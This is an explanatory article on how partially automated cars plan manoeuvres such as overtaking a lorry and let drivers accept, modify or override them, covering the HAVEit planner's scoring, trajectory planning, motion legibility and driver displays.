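# How automated cars offer drivers decisions they can accept, change or override

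## What it means to share a driving decision

Partially automated cars steer, brake and accelerate by themselves while a human driver keeps watch. Some cars also plan manoeuvres, which are discrete driving actions that last several seconds, such as keeping the lane, following the vehicle ahead or overtaking it. Software called the planner proposes these manoeuvres and computes a trajectory for each one, which is the exact path and speed the car would follow from moment to moment. The automation consists of the planner, the controller that turns a trajectory into steering and braking, and the displays and controls in front of the driver.

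Once a car can plan an overtaking manoeuvre, its designers must decide how much say the driver has in it. They can leave the driver none, as developers of fully driverless cars aim to do. Or they can build a car that can drive itself but keeps the driver "meaningfully involved", the aim that Flemisch, Nashashibi and colleagues describe in *Towards Highly Automated Driving* (2010) for the European research project HAVEit. Much of the vocabulary for this second approach is older than automated cars, and researchers still dispute what some of the words mean.

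### A car behind a lorry

For example, a car is travelling at 110 km/h in the right lane of a motorway with two lanes in each direction, in a country that drives on the right. It is closing on a lorry doing 90, while a faster car approaches from behind in the left lane at 130 km/h. The first car gains on the lorry by 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres every second. If they are 100 metres apart, the gap will shrink in nine seconds to 50 metres, a distance the lorry covers in about two seconds. If the faster car is 50 metres behind the first, it will draw level in the same nine seconds.

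The car will soon have to change speed or lane, and it has more than one reasonable option. It can pull out at once and accelerate, but the driver behind may have to ease off. It can slow to 90 and follow the lorry until the left lane clears. Or it can lose a little speed early, let the faster car by and pull out behind it without dropping to the lorry's speed. A patient driver and a hurried one would choose differently.

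Terken and Pfleging (2020) discuss almost the same scene in *Toward Shared Control Between Automated Vehicles and Users*. They start with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. It tends to accelerate sluggishly after slowing down, so a car that pulls out from behind the trucks gets in the way of traffic in the left lane. They also expect automation not to use gaps that a driver would find manageable. In a variant of the scene, the driver has to leave at the next exit and thinks there is still room to pass two trucks first, but the automation stays behind them.

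### Three levels of driving

Traffic researchers commonly divide driving into three levels, following the psychologist John Michon. Strategic decisions concern the journey, including its destination, arrival time and kind of route. Tactical decisions concern manoeuvres, such as whether to overtake and which lane to use. At the operational level, the driver or the automation steers and works the pedals to carry out the manoeuvre.

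The levels form a chain in which the output of each level is the goal of the one below. *A topology of shared control systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) describes this chain for driving. A destination yields a sequence of manoeuvres, and each manoeuvre yields a sequence of stages, such as checking that the next lane is empty, matching its speed and deciding to move across. Each stage yields a target, such as a distance to hold, and the operational level turns that target into a rate of braking or turning. The paper adds a fourth level, execution, for the signals that reach motors or muscles. The border between tactical and operational is a little blurred. The paper lists car following as an operational task, which it is while the car is doing it, but choosing to follow the lorry rather than overtake it is tactical.

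Driver and automation can differ at any of these levels. Behind the lorry, the driver may want to take an exit that is not on the programmed route. They may share a route but differ over whether to pull out. If they agree to pull out, the driver may still find the swing to the left too abrupt or the acceleration too weak. A difference at a higher level also affects the levels below it. If the driver has decided to take that exit without telling the car, overtaking becomes the wrong manoeuvre for a reason the car's sensors cannot detect.

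Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) report such differences in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*. They interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot, which combines automatic steering with adaptive cruise control, and of FSD Beta, which extended it beyond motorways. They sorted the unwanted actions that users reported by level. The strategic level covered wrong routes. The tactical level covered lane changes that were unexpected, unnecessary, too aggressive or too cautious, and speed choices that led drivers to step in, for example to overtake a slower vehicle. The operational level covered sudden hard braking, jerky steering and steering towards traffic in the next lane. The interviews show that people disagree with the automation at every level, but not how often. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited through Tesla forums and social media, and 91% of their respondents were men.

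Behaviour on the road points to the tactical level in particular. *Characterizing the use of Tesla’s Auto Lane Change Feature in Driver-Initiated Maneuvers* (2022) examined 5,154 lane changes from more than 691 hours of everyday driving by 19 people. The drivers changed lanes by hand more often than they let the car do it, although they used Autopilot more than they drove manually. Many seem to have been content to let the car control steering and speed but changed lanes themselves. However, the sample is small, and the counts do not show whether the drivers distrusted the feature, found it slow or acted from habit.

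Abbink and colleagues recommend modelling automation on human behaviour to reduce conflicts between driver and car. Terken and Pfleging doubt that making a car drive like its owner would be enough to prevent disagreement, because what a driver wants varies with the situation and people do not always want to be driven the way they drive. In one experiment that Terken and Pfleging cite, both assertive and defensive drivers preferred an automated car to drive defensively.

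The more radical answer is to give the driver no say at all. Its supporters point out that human error causes most accidents, by common estimates 70 to 90% of them. Terken and Pfleging reply that a car which always drives defensively and follows the rules will frustrate people, who may then refuse to buy it or switch the automation off. Their argument is conceptual and rests on eleven everyday scenes, chosen from traffic observations and talks with colleagues and experts, with assumptions about how an automated car would behave in each. Some of the scenes weaken the argument. In two of them the driver wants to break the speed limit, and in another the driver wants to edge through pedestrians who have right of way. A driver's say is much easier to defend in the lorry example, where following and overtaking can both be lawful and safe.

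It is also uncertain whether drivers want a say in these decisions. Terken and Pfleging cite a simulator study in which participants wanted to influence manoeuvres such as overtaking and parking. But these participants had nothing else to do during the drive. Someone reading or texting might resent being asked.

### Supervisory, traded and shared control

The terms for dividing work between a person and a machine come from research on remote-controlled robots. In 1967 William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan introduced supervisory control, in which a person sets intermediate goals and the machine achieves them on its own. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank, writing about undersea vehicles, distinguished two further arrangements. In shared control, as Abbink and colleagues quote them, "both human and computer are active at the same time". In traded control, the human and computer take turns.

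A driver behind a lorry can overtake it under supervisory, traded or shared control. Under supervisory control, the driver tells the car to overtake, perhaps by touching a screen, and the automation carries out the manoeuvre. Under traded control, the driver takes the wheel, passes the lorry by hand and then returns control to the automation. Under shared control, both steer at once. The driver turns left while a motor in the steering column pulls gently towards the lane centre, and their combined input determines the car's path. A single overtaking manoeuvre can mix these arrangements, since the driver may use supervisory control at the tactical level and shared control at the operational level.

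Beyond that core, definitions of shared control differ enough to mislead readers. One example is a driver who steers while adaptive cruise control manages the speed. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) counts this as shared control "at the task level", because the driver has given part of the job to the machine. Toshiyuki Inagaki's definition also includes it, as partitioning, but according to *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (Marcano, Díaz and colleagues, 2020), most researchers in the field would leave it out. Abbink and colleagues class adaptive cruise control as traded control of the car's speed. Wang and colleagues also mistakenly swap the two definitions of 1978, so that "traded" means acting simultaneously.

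Under the strictest definition, from Abbink and colleagues, human and robot must act together in one continuous cycle of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could perform alone under ideal circumstances. This rules out taking turns, as well as lane-departure warnings and decision aids, which help a driver to perceive but do not act. It does allow sharing at the tactical level, provided that both parties shape the decision. Terken and Pfleging use "shared" more loosely, for a driver who tells the car to overtake and leaves the steering to it. Calling this by its older name, supervisory control, is clearer because "shared" then refers only to two parties acting on the same task at the same moment.

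Traded control lets the driver attend to something else, as long as the car hands back control early enough. Marcano and colleagues see this handover as its main weakness, because drivers come to trust the automation too much and then fail to regain control when asked at short notice. Shared control should avoid this by keeping the driver active throughout, but Abbink and colleagues, who favour it, concede that solid evidence is lacking. Researchers, including Abbink and colleagues, have mostly tested such systems in the conditions they designed them for.

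In one direct comparison, on busy expressways around Minneapolis and Saint Paul, drivers preferred an accelerator pedal that pushed back against the foot to both adaptive cruise control and driving unaided. They preferred it to the cruise control mainly because they had to re-engage the cruise control every time traffic fell below 40 miles per hour, so that preference reflects the product's minimum speed as much as it reflects traded control.

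### Four responses to an automated decision

If the automation plans to follow a lorry, the driver can accept the plan, modify it, override it, or choose another manoeuvre.

Acceptance may require an act, such as pressing a button to confirm, or nothing at all, if the car proceeds unless the driver objects. Designers of automation have long placed these on a scale of human involvement that runs from choosing among the machine's proposals, through vetoing its decision, to having no part in it. The difference matters most when the driver stops paying attention. If the driver looks away, a car that needs confirmation before overtaking a lorry will stay behind it, but one that proceeds unless vetoed will overtake.

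A driver can choose another manoeuvre, such as having the automation overtake instead of follow. The automation still does the driving and can decline, so the driver's choice is a request, even if the car carries it out nearly every time. Terken and Pfleging want the car to check for itself whether the lane change is safe, and to stay within what it can handle.

A driver who modifies a decision keeps the manoeuvre but changes how the car performs it. The driver might ask for a longer gap to the lorry, a later move to the left or stronger acceleration. Adaptive cruise control already allows this in a limited way, with a button that sets the following distance. Terken and Pfleging distinguish settings that last a whole journey or longer from interventions in a single situation. A general setting such as "assertive" can influence how briskly the car pulls out, but it cannot convey the driver's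 judgement of a particular gap.

An override is an action that makes the car follow the driver's choice instead of the automation's. For example, if the driver steers left when the automation would have stayed in the lane, the car goes left. The automation may remain active during an override or switch off because of it. Drivers who disengage the automation, like those whom Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed, use the least selective form of override, since they give up help with steering and speed to reject one lane change.

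An override differs from a choice in that the driver makes the final decision. If the automation can block the driver's input, the driver has only made a request. Engineers call the procedure for settling such differences arbitration, and not every steering system settles them in the driver's favour.

### Who must watch the road

All four responses require the driver to know about the lorry. The usual guide to what drivers must attend to is a scale of driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, published by SAE International, an engineering standards body.

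At Levels 0 to 2 the driver must watch the road constantly, even when the car handles both steering and speed. Suryana, Nordhoff and Calvert (2025) describe Level 2 as assisting a driver who must stay vigilant and ready to take control. At Level 3 the driver may look away while the automation drives, but must take over on request. A Level 4 car can cope if nobody responds, for instance by steering to the emergency lane and stopping. Level 5 needs no qualified driver.

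The scale does not specify who picks the manoeuvre. A Level 2 car might change lanes unprompted or wait for the driver's signal, and a Level 4 car could accept a request to overtake. The level does affect how much the driver knows when the decision comes up. At Level 2 the driver should already have seen the faster car in the mirror. At Level 3 the same driver may be reading a magazine, and must notice a message, look up, find both vehicles, judge the gap and answer within the nine seconds. Terken and Pfleging therefore add their own requirement that the car must recognise that there is something to decide, tell the driver, and ask while the answer can still make a difference.

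### Understanding the choice in time and being able to change it

A driver has a real say only if they understand in time what the automation is about to do and can change it. Abbink and colleagues combine these conditions in a design rule that when the intentions of human and robot conflict, the robot should leave the human "the time and ability to influence the robot's actions". Their example is a wheelchair steered by brain signals, which has to communicate its chosen manoeuvre early enough for the user to overrule it.

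A car can meet one condition and fail the other. It might display its plan to overtake well in advance but offer no way to change it except switching everything off. Another car might yield to a light push on the wheel but give no sign of the manoeuvre until it is already moving left, with the faster car almost alongside. The driver can easily change the manoeuvre but has perhaps a second to do so. Researchers use the word legibility for how quickly and correctly an observer can tell what the automation is going to do. If the car behind the lorry takes four of the nine seconds to show its plan, the driver has five left to judge it and act.

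## How a planner lists and ranks manoeuvres

Before a car can show the driver its plan, the planner has to pick an available manoeuvre. The HAVEit project's engineers called their planner the co-pilot. It received a model of the lanes and nearby vehicles, built from laser scanner and camera data. Fast, simple algorithms scored a short list of manoeuvres, and another algorithm then computed trajectories for the best of them. Scoring came first to narrow the search and save computing time.

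### Eleven manoeuvres in a grid

*Real-time Dynamic Trajectory Planning for Highly Automated Driving in Highways* (Resende and Nashashibi, 2010) describes a planner with eleven possible manoeuvres. Nine combine a speed choice (accelerate, hold speed or decelerate) with a lane choice (move left, stay in lane or move right). The other two are a minimum-risk manoeuvre, in which the car comes to a gentle stop in the rightmost lane, and an emergency manoeuvre, in which it brakes fully to a standstill.

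In the lorry example, with 100 metres still between the car and the lorry, the nine ordinary manoeuvres would look like this:

| | Move left | Stay in the right lane | Move right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | Pull out ahead of the faster car and pass the lorry | Reach the lorry in less than 18 seconds | No lane |
| Hold speed | Pull out at 110 km/h, so the faster car has to slow down | Reach the lorry in 18 seconds | No lane |
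| Decelerate | Pull out below 110 km/h, so the faster car has to slow down more | Drop to the lorry's speed and follow it | No lane |

The grid has no cell for overtaking as a whole. Overtaking begins in the top left cell, and the co-pilot has to add the return to the right lane later as a separate lane change. The grid also has no cell for slowing slightly, letting the faster car pass and then pulling out. That plan and following the lorry both begin with decelerating in the right lane, so a driver who sees only the current cell cannot tell which one the car is carrying out.

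Two algorithms worked on the grid. According to Flemisch and colleagues, one of them calculated the collision risk of all eleven manoeuvres and discarded the riskiest early, so that other modules spent no time on them. Behind the lorry, it might discard accelerating in the right lane. The other algorithm rated the remaining manoeuvres on speed, comfort and fuel consumption, multiplied each rating by a weight and added the results:

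total score = (speed weight × speed) + (comfort weight × comfort) + (consumption weight × consumption)

HAVEit's engineers called a manoeuvre's score its valential. The score lies between 0 and 1, according to *Trajectory planning layer*, a textbook chapter from Budapest's technical university (BME).

Resende and Nashashibi describe the score a little differently, and include collision risk and traffic rules in it. A weighted sum alone is a poor safeguard against danger because a high rating on one measure can offset a low one on another, so a dangerous manoeuvre could rank first if it is fast enough. Discarding the riskiest manoeuvres beforehand prevents this, but only for risks above the threshold the engineers chose.

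### How the weights decide the lorry example

The ratings and weights in this example are invented. Overtaking is faster than following the lorry, but it is less comfortable and uses more fuel. The weights are listed in the order speed, comfort, consumption.

| Manoeuvre | Speed | Comfort | Consumption | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
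| Overtake | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Follow | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

With the first set of weights, overtaking wins with a score of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.73. With the second set, following wins, although nothing on the road has changed. Overtaking scores 0.5 higher than following on speed, but 0.3 lower on comfort and 0.4 lower on consumption. It therefore wins whenever 0.5 times the speed weight is greater than 0.3 times the comfort weight plus 0.4 times the consumption weight.

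Flemisch and colleagues write that the weights can "tune the character of the co-pilot". Whoever sets them has already made part of the decision to overtake. Resende and Nashashibi list a preferred speed among the driver's inputs but don't mention any way for the driver to set the weights.

### The manoeuvre tree and the fusion

A third algorithm ran alongside the two grid algorithms and built a manoeuvre tree. The root of the tree is the car's current manoeuvre, and the leaves are the manoeuvres that could feasibly follow it. The grid, by contrast, always starts from the same eleven entries.

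The tree algorithm calculated its valential with fuzzy logic, a method of reasoning in which a statement can be partly true. In another invented example, "the gap in the left lane is large" might be true to a degree of 0.6 and "the lorry is slow" to a degree of 0.8. The rule "if the gap is large and the lorry is slow, prefer the left lane" would then typically apply to a degree of 0.6, the lower of the two. As the faster car closes the gap, the preference for the left lane fades instead of switching off at an exact distance. The car can also continue its current manoeuvre if that manoeuvre's valential is above zero.

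HAVEit's engineers ran three algorithms for reliability and fused the results. Because the grid and the tree represent manoeuvres differently, the fusion had to map one representation onto the other. Resende and Nashashibi do not give a formula for this step. Running several algorithms protects against a fault in one of them, but not against errors in the model of the surroundings that all three used. If the sensors missed the faster car in the left lane, comparing the grid with the tree would not reveal it.

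### From scores to trajectories

After the fusion, the co-pilot computed one trajectory each for the left, current and right lanes, using the manoeuvre with the highest valential in each lane. It ranked the trajectories by these valentials, and the controller followed the top-ranked one. The trajectory planner could not switch to another manoeuvre, so if an obstacle blocked the way, the trajectory stopped short of it. Only the manoeuvre stage could select a manoeuvre that went around it.

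These three trajectories may not represent the three best manoeuvres. Suppose that accelerating into the left lane scores 0.73, moving left at a steady speed scores 0.70 and following the lorry scores 0.65. The steady lane change is the second-best manoeuvre, but the planner drops it because a better one leads to the same lane, even though the driver might have preferred it.

For the trajectory itself, the demonstrator car used a fifth-degree polynomial, which is an equation with six coefficients. Six conditions determine the sideways movement in a lane change. They fix the car's position at the start and at the end, and they require its sideways speed and sideways acceleration to be zero at both moments. If D is the distance to the new lane and T the duration, the solution is

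y(t) = D × (10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵), where s = t/T.

When the planner spreads a 3.5-metre move to the left over five seconds, the car has moved only 20 centimetres after one second and 1.1 metres after two. Because the movement is smooth, the driver can learn little from it at first.

Resende and Nashashibi compared this method with one that searches through possible combinations of steering and acceleration. The polynomial took 16 milliseconds to compute and the search took 250. The search was more flexible among many obstacles, but the polynomial suited motorways. Their test scene had three lanes and an obstacle in the middle one. They report computing times and how the trajectories behaved, but do not compare the co-pilot's rankings with what drivers would have chosen.

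### What the demonstrator finally did

The list was shorter by the end of the project. Vanholme (2012), one of the grid's developers, reports in *Highly Automated Driving on Highways based on Legal Safety* that the grid and the tree in the final demonstrator each scored five manoeuvres: keeping the lane, changing to the right, changing to the left, the minimum-risk manoeuvre and emergency braking. Accelerating and decelerating were no longer separate options, because the planner worked out a suitable speed for each lane.

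The car changed lanes only if the grid, the tree and the trajectory planner all gave the lane change a high valential. In highly automated driving, the driver also had to acknowledge the lane change. Keeping the lane needed no such agreement, so if the car was behind a lorry and the algorithms disagreed, it would stay there.

Vanholme's version of the grid also relied much less on weighing one merit against another, because most of its tests were pass or fail. A lane change received a penalty of 1, which normally ruled it out, if it crossed a continuous line or forced a vehicle behind to slow down. Only the penalty for a collision was graded. It rose with the square of the difference in speed at impact, so that if the car could not avoid a crash, it would choose the mildest one. Among the trajectories that passed every test, the planner recommended the left lane if the car could go faster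 there, and the right lane if the car would lose no speed there. Otherwise it recommended staying in the current lane.

In the lorry example, assume the driver has set a maximum speed of 130 km/h and the faster car is 50 metres behind in the left lane. With the "sportive" settings in Vanholme's simulator tests, the minimum gap between vehicles was 1.3 seconds, or 47 metres at 130 km/h, and the strongest acceleration was 2.25 metres per second squared. If the automated car pulls out and accelerates at that rate, the faster car closes to about 43 metres before their speeds match. This is less than the minimum gap, so the planner rules out the lane change and the automated car waits until the faster car has passed. If the driver has set a maximum of 90 km/h, the planner will not recommend overtaking, because the left lane offers no gain in speed. The driver therefore influences the ranking through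 the speed setting, perhaps without realising it.

The real demonstrator could not have judged this with its own sensors. Vanholme writes that it had no description of vehicles behind or beside it, and that the team assumed their presence was known where a scenario required it. The test-track demonstrations show that the planning software ran in a real car, but not that the car could judge a gap in the left lane.

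### Scoring the manoeuvre or the trajectory

Some of the same researchers divided the work differently in a related planner, proposed in *Maneuver-Based Trajectory Planning for Highly Autonomous Vehicles on Real Road With Traffic* (Glaser, Vanholme and colleagues, 2010). It first finds a group of feasible manoeuvres, aiming to minimise the risk of a collision. It then evaluates several trajectories within that group and optimises them for travel time, traffic rules, consumption and comfort.

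The HAVEit grid of 2010 rated comfort before the co-pilot had computed a trajectory. Glaser and colleagues rate the comfort of the trajectory itself, which makes more sense when a driver is choosing. How comfortable overtaking is depends on whether the car pulls out early and gently or late and sharply. A single rating of 0.6 for overtaking must be based on some typical way of doing it. If the gentle version would score 0.8, a driver who cares about comfort may lose an option that would have suited them.

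The drawback is the extra computation. Glaser and colleagues designed their planner for a processor with a clock frequency below 150 MHz and 150 kB of working memory, so that it could run on the kind of computer that controls a car's engine. An earlier version, described in the 2009 paper *Manoeuvre-based trajectory planning for highly autonomous vehicles on real road with traffic*, computed every possibility within the chosen group only if the processor had capacity to spare. The textbook chapter from BME describes a similar compromise in HAVEit. The co-pilot examined the best manoeuvres first and stopped when its time ran out, so it might never examine a manoeuvre with a poor initial score more closely.

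### What a ranked list hides

The planner removes some manoeuvres before the driver sees a list such as "overtake" above "follow". Pulling out might be missing because it is dangerous, breaks a traffic rule or leads to the same lane as a better option. Vanholme's design gives the driver part of the explanation. If the planner rejects a lane that the driver asks for, it sends the reason to the display, such as a vehicle in that lane or a continuous line.

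Some reasons for rejecting a manoeuvre would be hard for a driver to accept even with an explanation. Vanholme's planner assumes that an unseen vehicle, which he calls a phantom, may be approaching just beyond sensor range. It rejects a lane change if the phantom would have to brake too hard. A driver who can see in the mirror that the lane is empty beyond that range has better information than the planner and will find the refusal puzzling.

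In an emergency, the list can be empty. Vanholme argues that his planner always finds a safe trajectory in the car's own lane as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. Xu, Sainct and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Vehicle Trajectory Planning in an Autonomous Decision Support Framework*, point out that the same planner may find no collision-free trajectory when others break the rules. They added a separate emergency planner and a module that decides when to switch to it.

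A ranking also hides how close the options are. If the weights in the invented example are 0.4, 0.36 and 0.24, overtaking scores 0.696 and following scores 0.700. The planner ranks following first, but the two are practically equal. Asking the driver is most useful and does the least harm in cases like this, because the scores barely favour either option. A display that shows only the top option would make this case look the same as one in which following wins by a wide margin.

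Showing the scores would help only if drivers understood them. A weighted score shows only how well a manoeuvre does on the chosen measures with the chosen weights. A score of 0.73 for overtaking does not mean that overtaking has a 73% chance of being safe or of being the right decision. The scores for overtaking and following add up to 1.38, but the probabilities of two alternatives cannot add up to more than 1. The score also does not show how uncertain the sensors' estimate of the faster car's speed is.

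The ranking is also unstable when two options have nearly equal scores. If the comfort rating for overtaking rises from 0.60 to 0.62 in the last example, its total becomes 0.703 and it moves into first place. A trajectory planner that takes 16 milliseconds to run could in principle update its result about sixty times a second, far faster than anyone can read a message. The driver might start to approve one manoeuvre and find that the car now recommends another. Engineers can prevent this by requiring a new option to lead by a certain margin before it replaces the old one. This makes the display steadier, but for short periods it shows an option that no longer ranks first.

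### Planners that keep many candidates

With more computing power, a planner can consider many more trajectories. *Merit Based Motion Planning* describes a planner that maps the states the car could reach, generates candidate trajectories to represent them and rates each candidate on several indicators, rather than looking for a single best trajectory. The designers can then select among the candidates to suit different driving styles, as HAVEit's engineers could by changing the weights.

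A large set of candidates can also indicate how difficult the situation is. Medina Lee's thesis on automated driving describes a supervisor module that assesses how suitable the candidates are, then uses the result to determine the complexity of the driving situation, the level of automation and finally how involved the person on board needs to be. HAVEit's ranking of three trajectories could show a driver which one came first, but it gave much less information about how much room for manoeuvre was left.

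More candidate trajectories do not necessarily give the driver more choice, because fifty that pull out at slightly different moments look like one option to a person. Homotopy, a concept from mathematics, provides a way to group them. Two trajectories belong to the same class if one can gradually change into the other without passing through another vehicle. *Estimation of Collective Maneuvers through Cooperative Multi-Agent Planning*, by Schulz, Hirsenkorn and colleagues, uses this idea to define manoeuvres by how several vehicles move relative to one another. The aim is to estimate what the surrounding traffic will do, but the same test would work for grouping a driver's options.

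In the lorry example, pulling out ahead of the faster car and pulling out behind it belong to different homotopy classes. Gradually delaying the lane change cannot turn one into the other, because at some point in between the two cars would collide. Most drivers would see these as separate choices, but HAVEit's list can hold only one trajectory into the left lane, so it cannot offer both. Homotopy classes do not capture every difference that drivers care about. For example, a gentle lane change and a sharp one belong to the same class if both put the car ahead of the faster one.

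Scores are harder to interpret when a planner learns from data. With a weighted sum, an engineer can trace a surprising ranking to a rating or a weight. A neural network might learn to give high scores to trajectories that resemble what human drivers did, or that led to few collisions in simulation. A score of 0.7 would mean something different in each case, and the driver could not work out from either score why the planner ranked overtaking first.

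The European research project AITHENA is trying to make machine-learned driving decisions easier to follow. Its *Use Case 3* proposes combining these decisions with human-readable traffic rules, which the developers encode in detailed maps. Where possible, the car is meant to show its decisions before it acts, so that the occupants have a chance to understand them. AITHENA's *D3.3 Report on final AI algorithm development* (2026) places "hybrid AI motion planning" under explainable and robust decision making. The plan is for the car to explain the manoeuvre it has selected, which is a more modest goal than offering the occupants a choice. They may understand why the car is about to follow a lorry without knowing that overtaking was possible and scored almost as well.

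## How the car shows what it intends

A car shows its plan through its movement and through signals meant for the driver, such as symbols, sounds, vibrations and sentences. Even in a car without a display, the driver can infer some of its plan when it starts to drift or slow down. Robotics researchers have worked out in some detail how much an observer can infer from movement alone.

### Predictable and legible motion

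*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Predictable motion matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Legible motion lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it early and with confidence. If a robot hand reaches for one of two side-by-side cups, a straight path is predictable, but at first the hand could be heading for either cup. If the hand swings wide of the wrong cup, the observer recognises the goal sooner, although the path is unexpected.

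Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, put both properties into formulas. They assume that people expect efficient movement, and they measure inefficiency by a cost C, such as the length of the path. The predictability of a trajectory ξ is then

predictability(ξ) = exp(−C(ξ))

so the cheapest trajectory is the most predictable. For legibility, they model the observer as someone who applies Bayes' rule to the possible goals G while watching:

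P(G | movement so far) ∝ P(movement so far | G) × P(G)

Here P(G) is the probability that the observer gave the goal before the movement began. A trajectory is legible if the probability of the true goal, G*, rises quickly. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a score for this, which averages that probability over the duration T of the movement:

legibility(ξ) = ∫₀ᵀ P(G* | movement up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫₀ᵀ f(t) dt

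The weight f(t) is larger at the start, so early recognition counts most.

A lane change on HAVEit's polynomial is predictable but slow to become legible. It moves the car only 20 centimetres to the left in the first second, and a car that is keeping its lane may drift as far. Suppose the driver thinks beforehand that a lane change has a probability of 0.3. Suppose also that a drift of this size has a probability of 0.9 if the car is changing lanes and 0.3 if it is not. These probabilities are invented. After one second, the probability of a lane change is

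(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.56

which is hardly better than a coin toss. Now let the planner begin with a bolder drift of 60 centimetres. A car keeping its lane rarely does this, so its probability might be 0.03. Few cars change lanes this way either, so the probability for a lane change might fall from 0.9 to 0.6. The driver's estimate still rises to 0.18 ÷ 0.201, or 0.90. The bolder start is less predictable and more legible.

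The whole manoeuvre can be scored by giving its five seconds weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the driver's estimate after two seconds is 0.95 on the ordinary path and 0.99 on the bolder one, and is 1 on both from the third second on, the ordinary lane change scores 0.84 and the bolder one 0.96. Almost all of the difference comes from the first second. A turn signal that starts before the car moves would make the car's intention clearer than either path alone. If the signal raises the driver's initial estimate to 0.95, the ordinary drift of 20 centimetres raises it to 0.98.

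Exaggerating a robot's movement makes its goal clearer only up to a point. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, allowed their planner to exaggerate only within a certain region around the expected movement. Novice observers recognised the goal better when the movement stayed inside it, but movement beyond that region confused them and made them significantly less confident about what the robot intended. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites studies in which legible motion improved people's sense of safety, comfort and trust, and drew more informative feedback. That is encouraging for a driver who is supposed to correct a car, but a driver, unlike someone watching a robot reach for an object, also feels an exaggerated swerve.

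Other road users also observe the car. In *Coming In!*, 14 participants sat in the driver's seat of a virtual car and experienced an automated vehicle signalling a lane change in four ways. Sideways movement was highly legible but seemed aggressive. Because the participants were in other cars, the result applies to the driver approaching in the left lane rather than to the person inside the automated car. If the automated car behind the lorry drifts boldly sideways, it might inform one of them and alarm the other.

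Motion can violate an observer's expectations even when they know the goal. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) gives abrupt replanning and jitter as examples. If overtaking and following have nearly equal scores, a car might drift left, return to the lane centre and drift left again.

The driver also cannot tell two plans apart from the car's movement if both begin the same way. For example, the car would brake both to follow the lorry and to let the faster car pass first. Exaggerating the braking would not show which plan the car is following, so the car needs another signal.

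### What a display can convey

A display can show several things about a plan, and each of them helps the driver in a different way.

| Content | In the lorry example | Use to the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Current manoeuvre | Keeping the lane at 110 km/h | Noticing that the car is not doing what they assumed |
| Next manoeuvre | Moving left in four seconds | Objecting before the car moves |
| Alternatives | Following the lorry | Choosing something else |
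| Reason | The lorry is slower than the set speed | Checking whether the car has read the scene correctly |
| Confidence | The speed of the car behind is uncertain | Knowing when to look in the mirror |

The current manoeuvre is the easiest thing to show but the least useful for a decision, because by the time the display changes, the car has already started the new manoeuvre. A confidence level is ambiguous because it could refer to the sensors' estimate of the faster car's speed or to how much higher overtaking scored than following, and a single coloured bar would not show which.

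HAVEit's engineers designed their signals before the automation existed. A colleague played the part of the automation, using a steering wheel and accelerator pedal mechanically coupled to the driver's, which the engineers called the theatre technique. The resulting Automation Display had a monitor at the upper left, a list of automation modes on the right, and a window for preconditions and messages at the lower left. According to Flemisch and colleagues, it mainly showed the modes, meaning how much of the driving the automation was doing, and the transitions between them.

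The steering wheel and accelerator pedal conveyed the manoeuvres through haptic feedback, meaning forces or vibrations that the driver can feel. Continuous forces reflected the trajectory, a brief vibration signalled danger, and single or double ticks marked discrete manoeuvres. A driver who is looking out of the window can still feel a tick, and feels it in the hands or foot that would have to respond. But the driver has to learn the code, and a tick can convey very little. Before a lane change, for example, it cannot convey that the alternative was to follow the lorry, or why the planner rejected that option.

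An early simulator test suggests that a screen alone is not enough. Sixteen people drove a 50-minute motorway course, eight manually and eight with automated steering and speed. A visual interface showed the state of the system and its requests to take over. The drivers considered the sounds more necessary than the visual feedback, which some did not notice. The drivers using automation also reacted later than the manual drivers to sudden events that the automation had failed to detect. The test had only eight people per group, and it cannot isolate the effect of the display because it compared automated with manual driving. Still, drivers who overlook the screen will not see the alternatives it lists, however well designed the list is, and no display can show an obstacle that the car has missed.

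Assistance systems usually inform the driver one function at a time. Behind the lorry, the cruise control might show a vehicle ahead, a lamp in the mirror might light up for the faster car, and a lane-departure warning might sound as the car crosses the line. The driver has to combine these signals to understand the situation. In *Human-Machine Cooperation in Highly Automated Driving*, Krähling, Lages and colleagues propose replacing them with one display that shows how the car has interpreted the situation, before there is anything to warn about. Their main use case is almost the same as the lorry example. They describe a concept and report no user test, so it remains open whether drivers would understand the single display faster than separate signals.

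### How much information helps

Experiments on explanations have not produced a simple rule for how much a car should show. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) compared three levels of explanation with a control condition. The levels are based on a common way of dividing situation awareness into perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. For a car approaching a slower lorry, the explanations might be "lorry ahead", "the lorry is slower than this car" and "the gap will close in nine seconds".

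Participants trusted the car significantly more at the middle level than at the lowest or highest. According to the paper, this was because the lowest level gave too little information and the highest added redundant information. However, the middle level imposed a higher mental workload than the control condition or the lowest level, especially when the explanations were only visual.

Adding information did not always increase workload. At the highest level, workload was close to that of the control group, which may be due to the design of the experiment, according to the paper. The study measured trust, satisfaction and workload, but not how quickly a driver can spot and reject a bad plan, which matters most when the driver has nine seconds to decide.

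The content of the information seems to matter as well as the amount. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) summarises several earlier experiments. In one, showing the car's own planned trajectory increased trust, but showing the predicted trajectories of other road users increased cognitive load. In another, an augmented-reality display that marked the kinds of object the car had recognised improved situation awareness but did not change trust or cognitive load. In a third, a simple human-like symbol for uncertainty raised situation awareness and trust.

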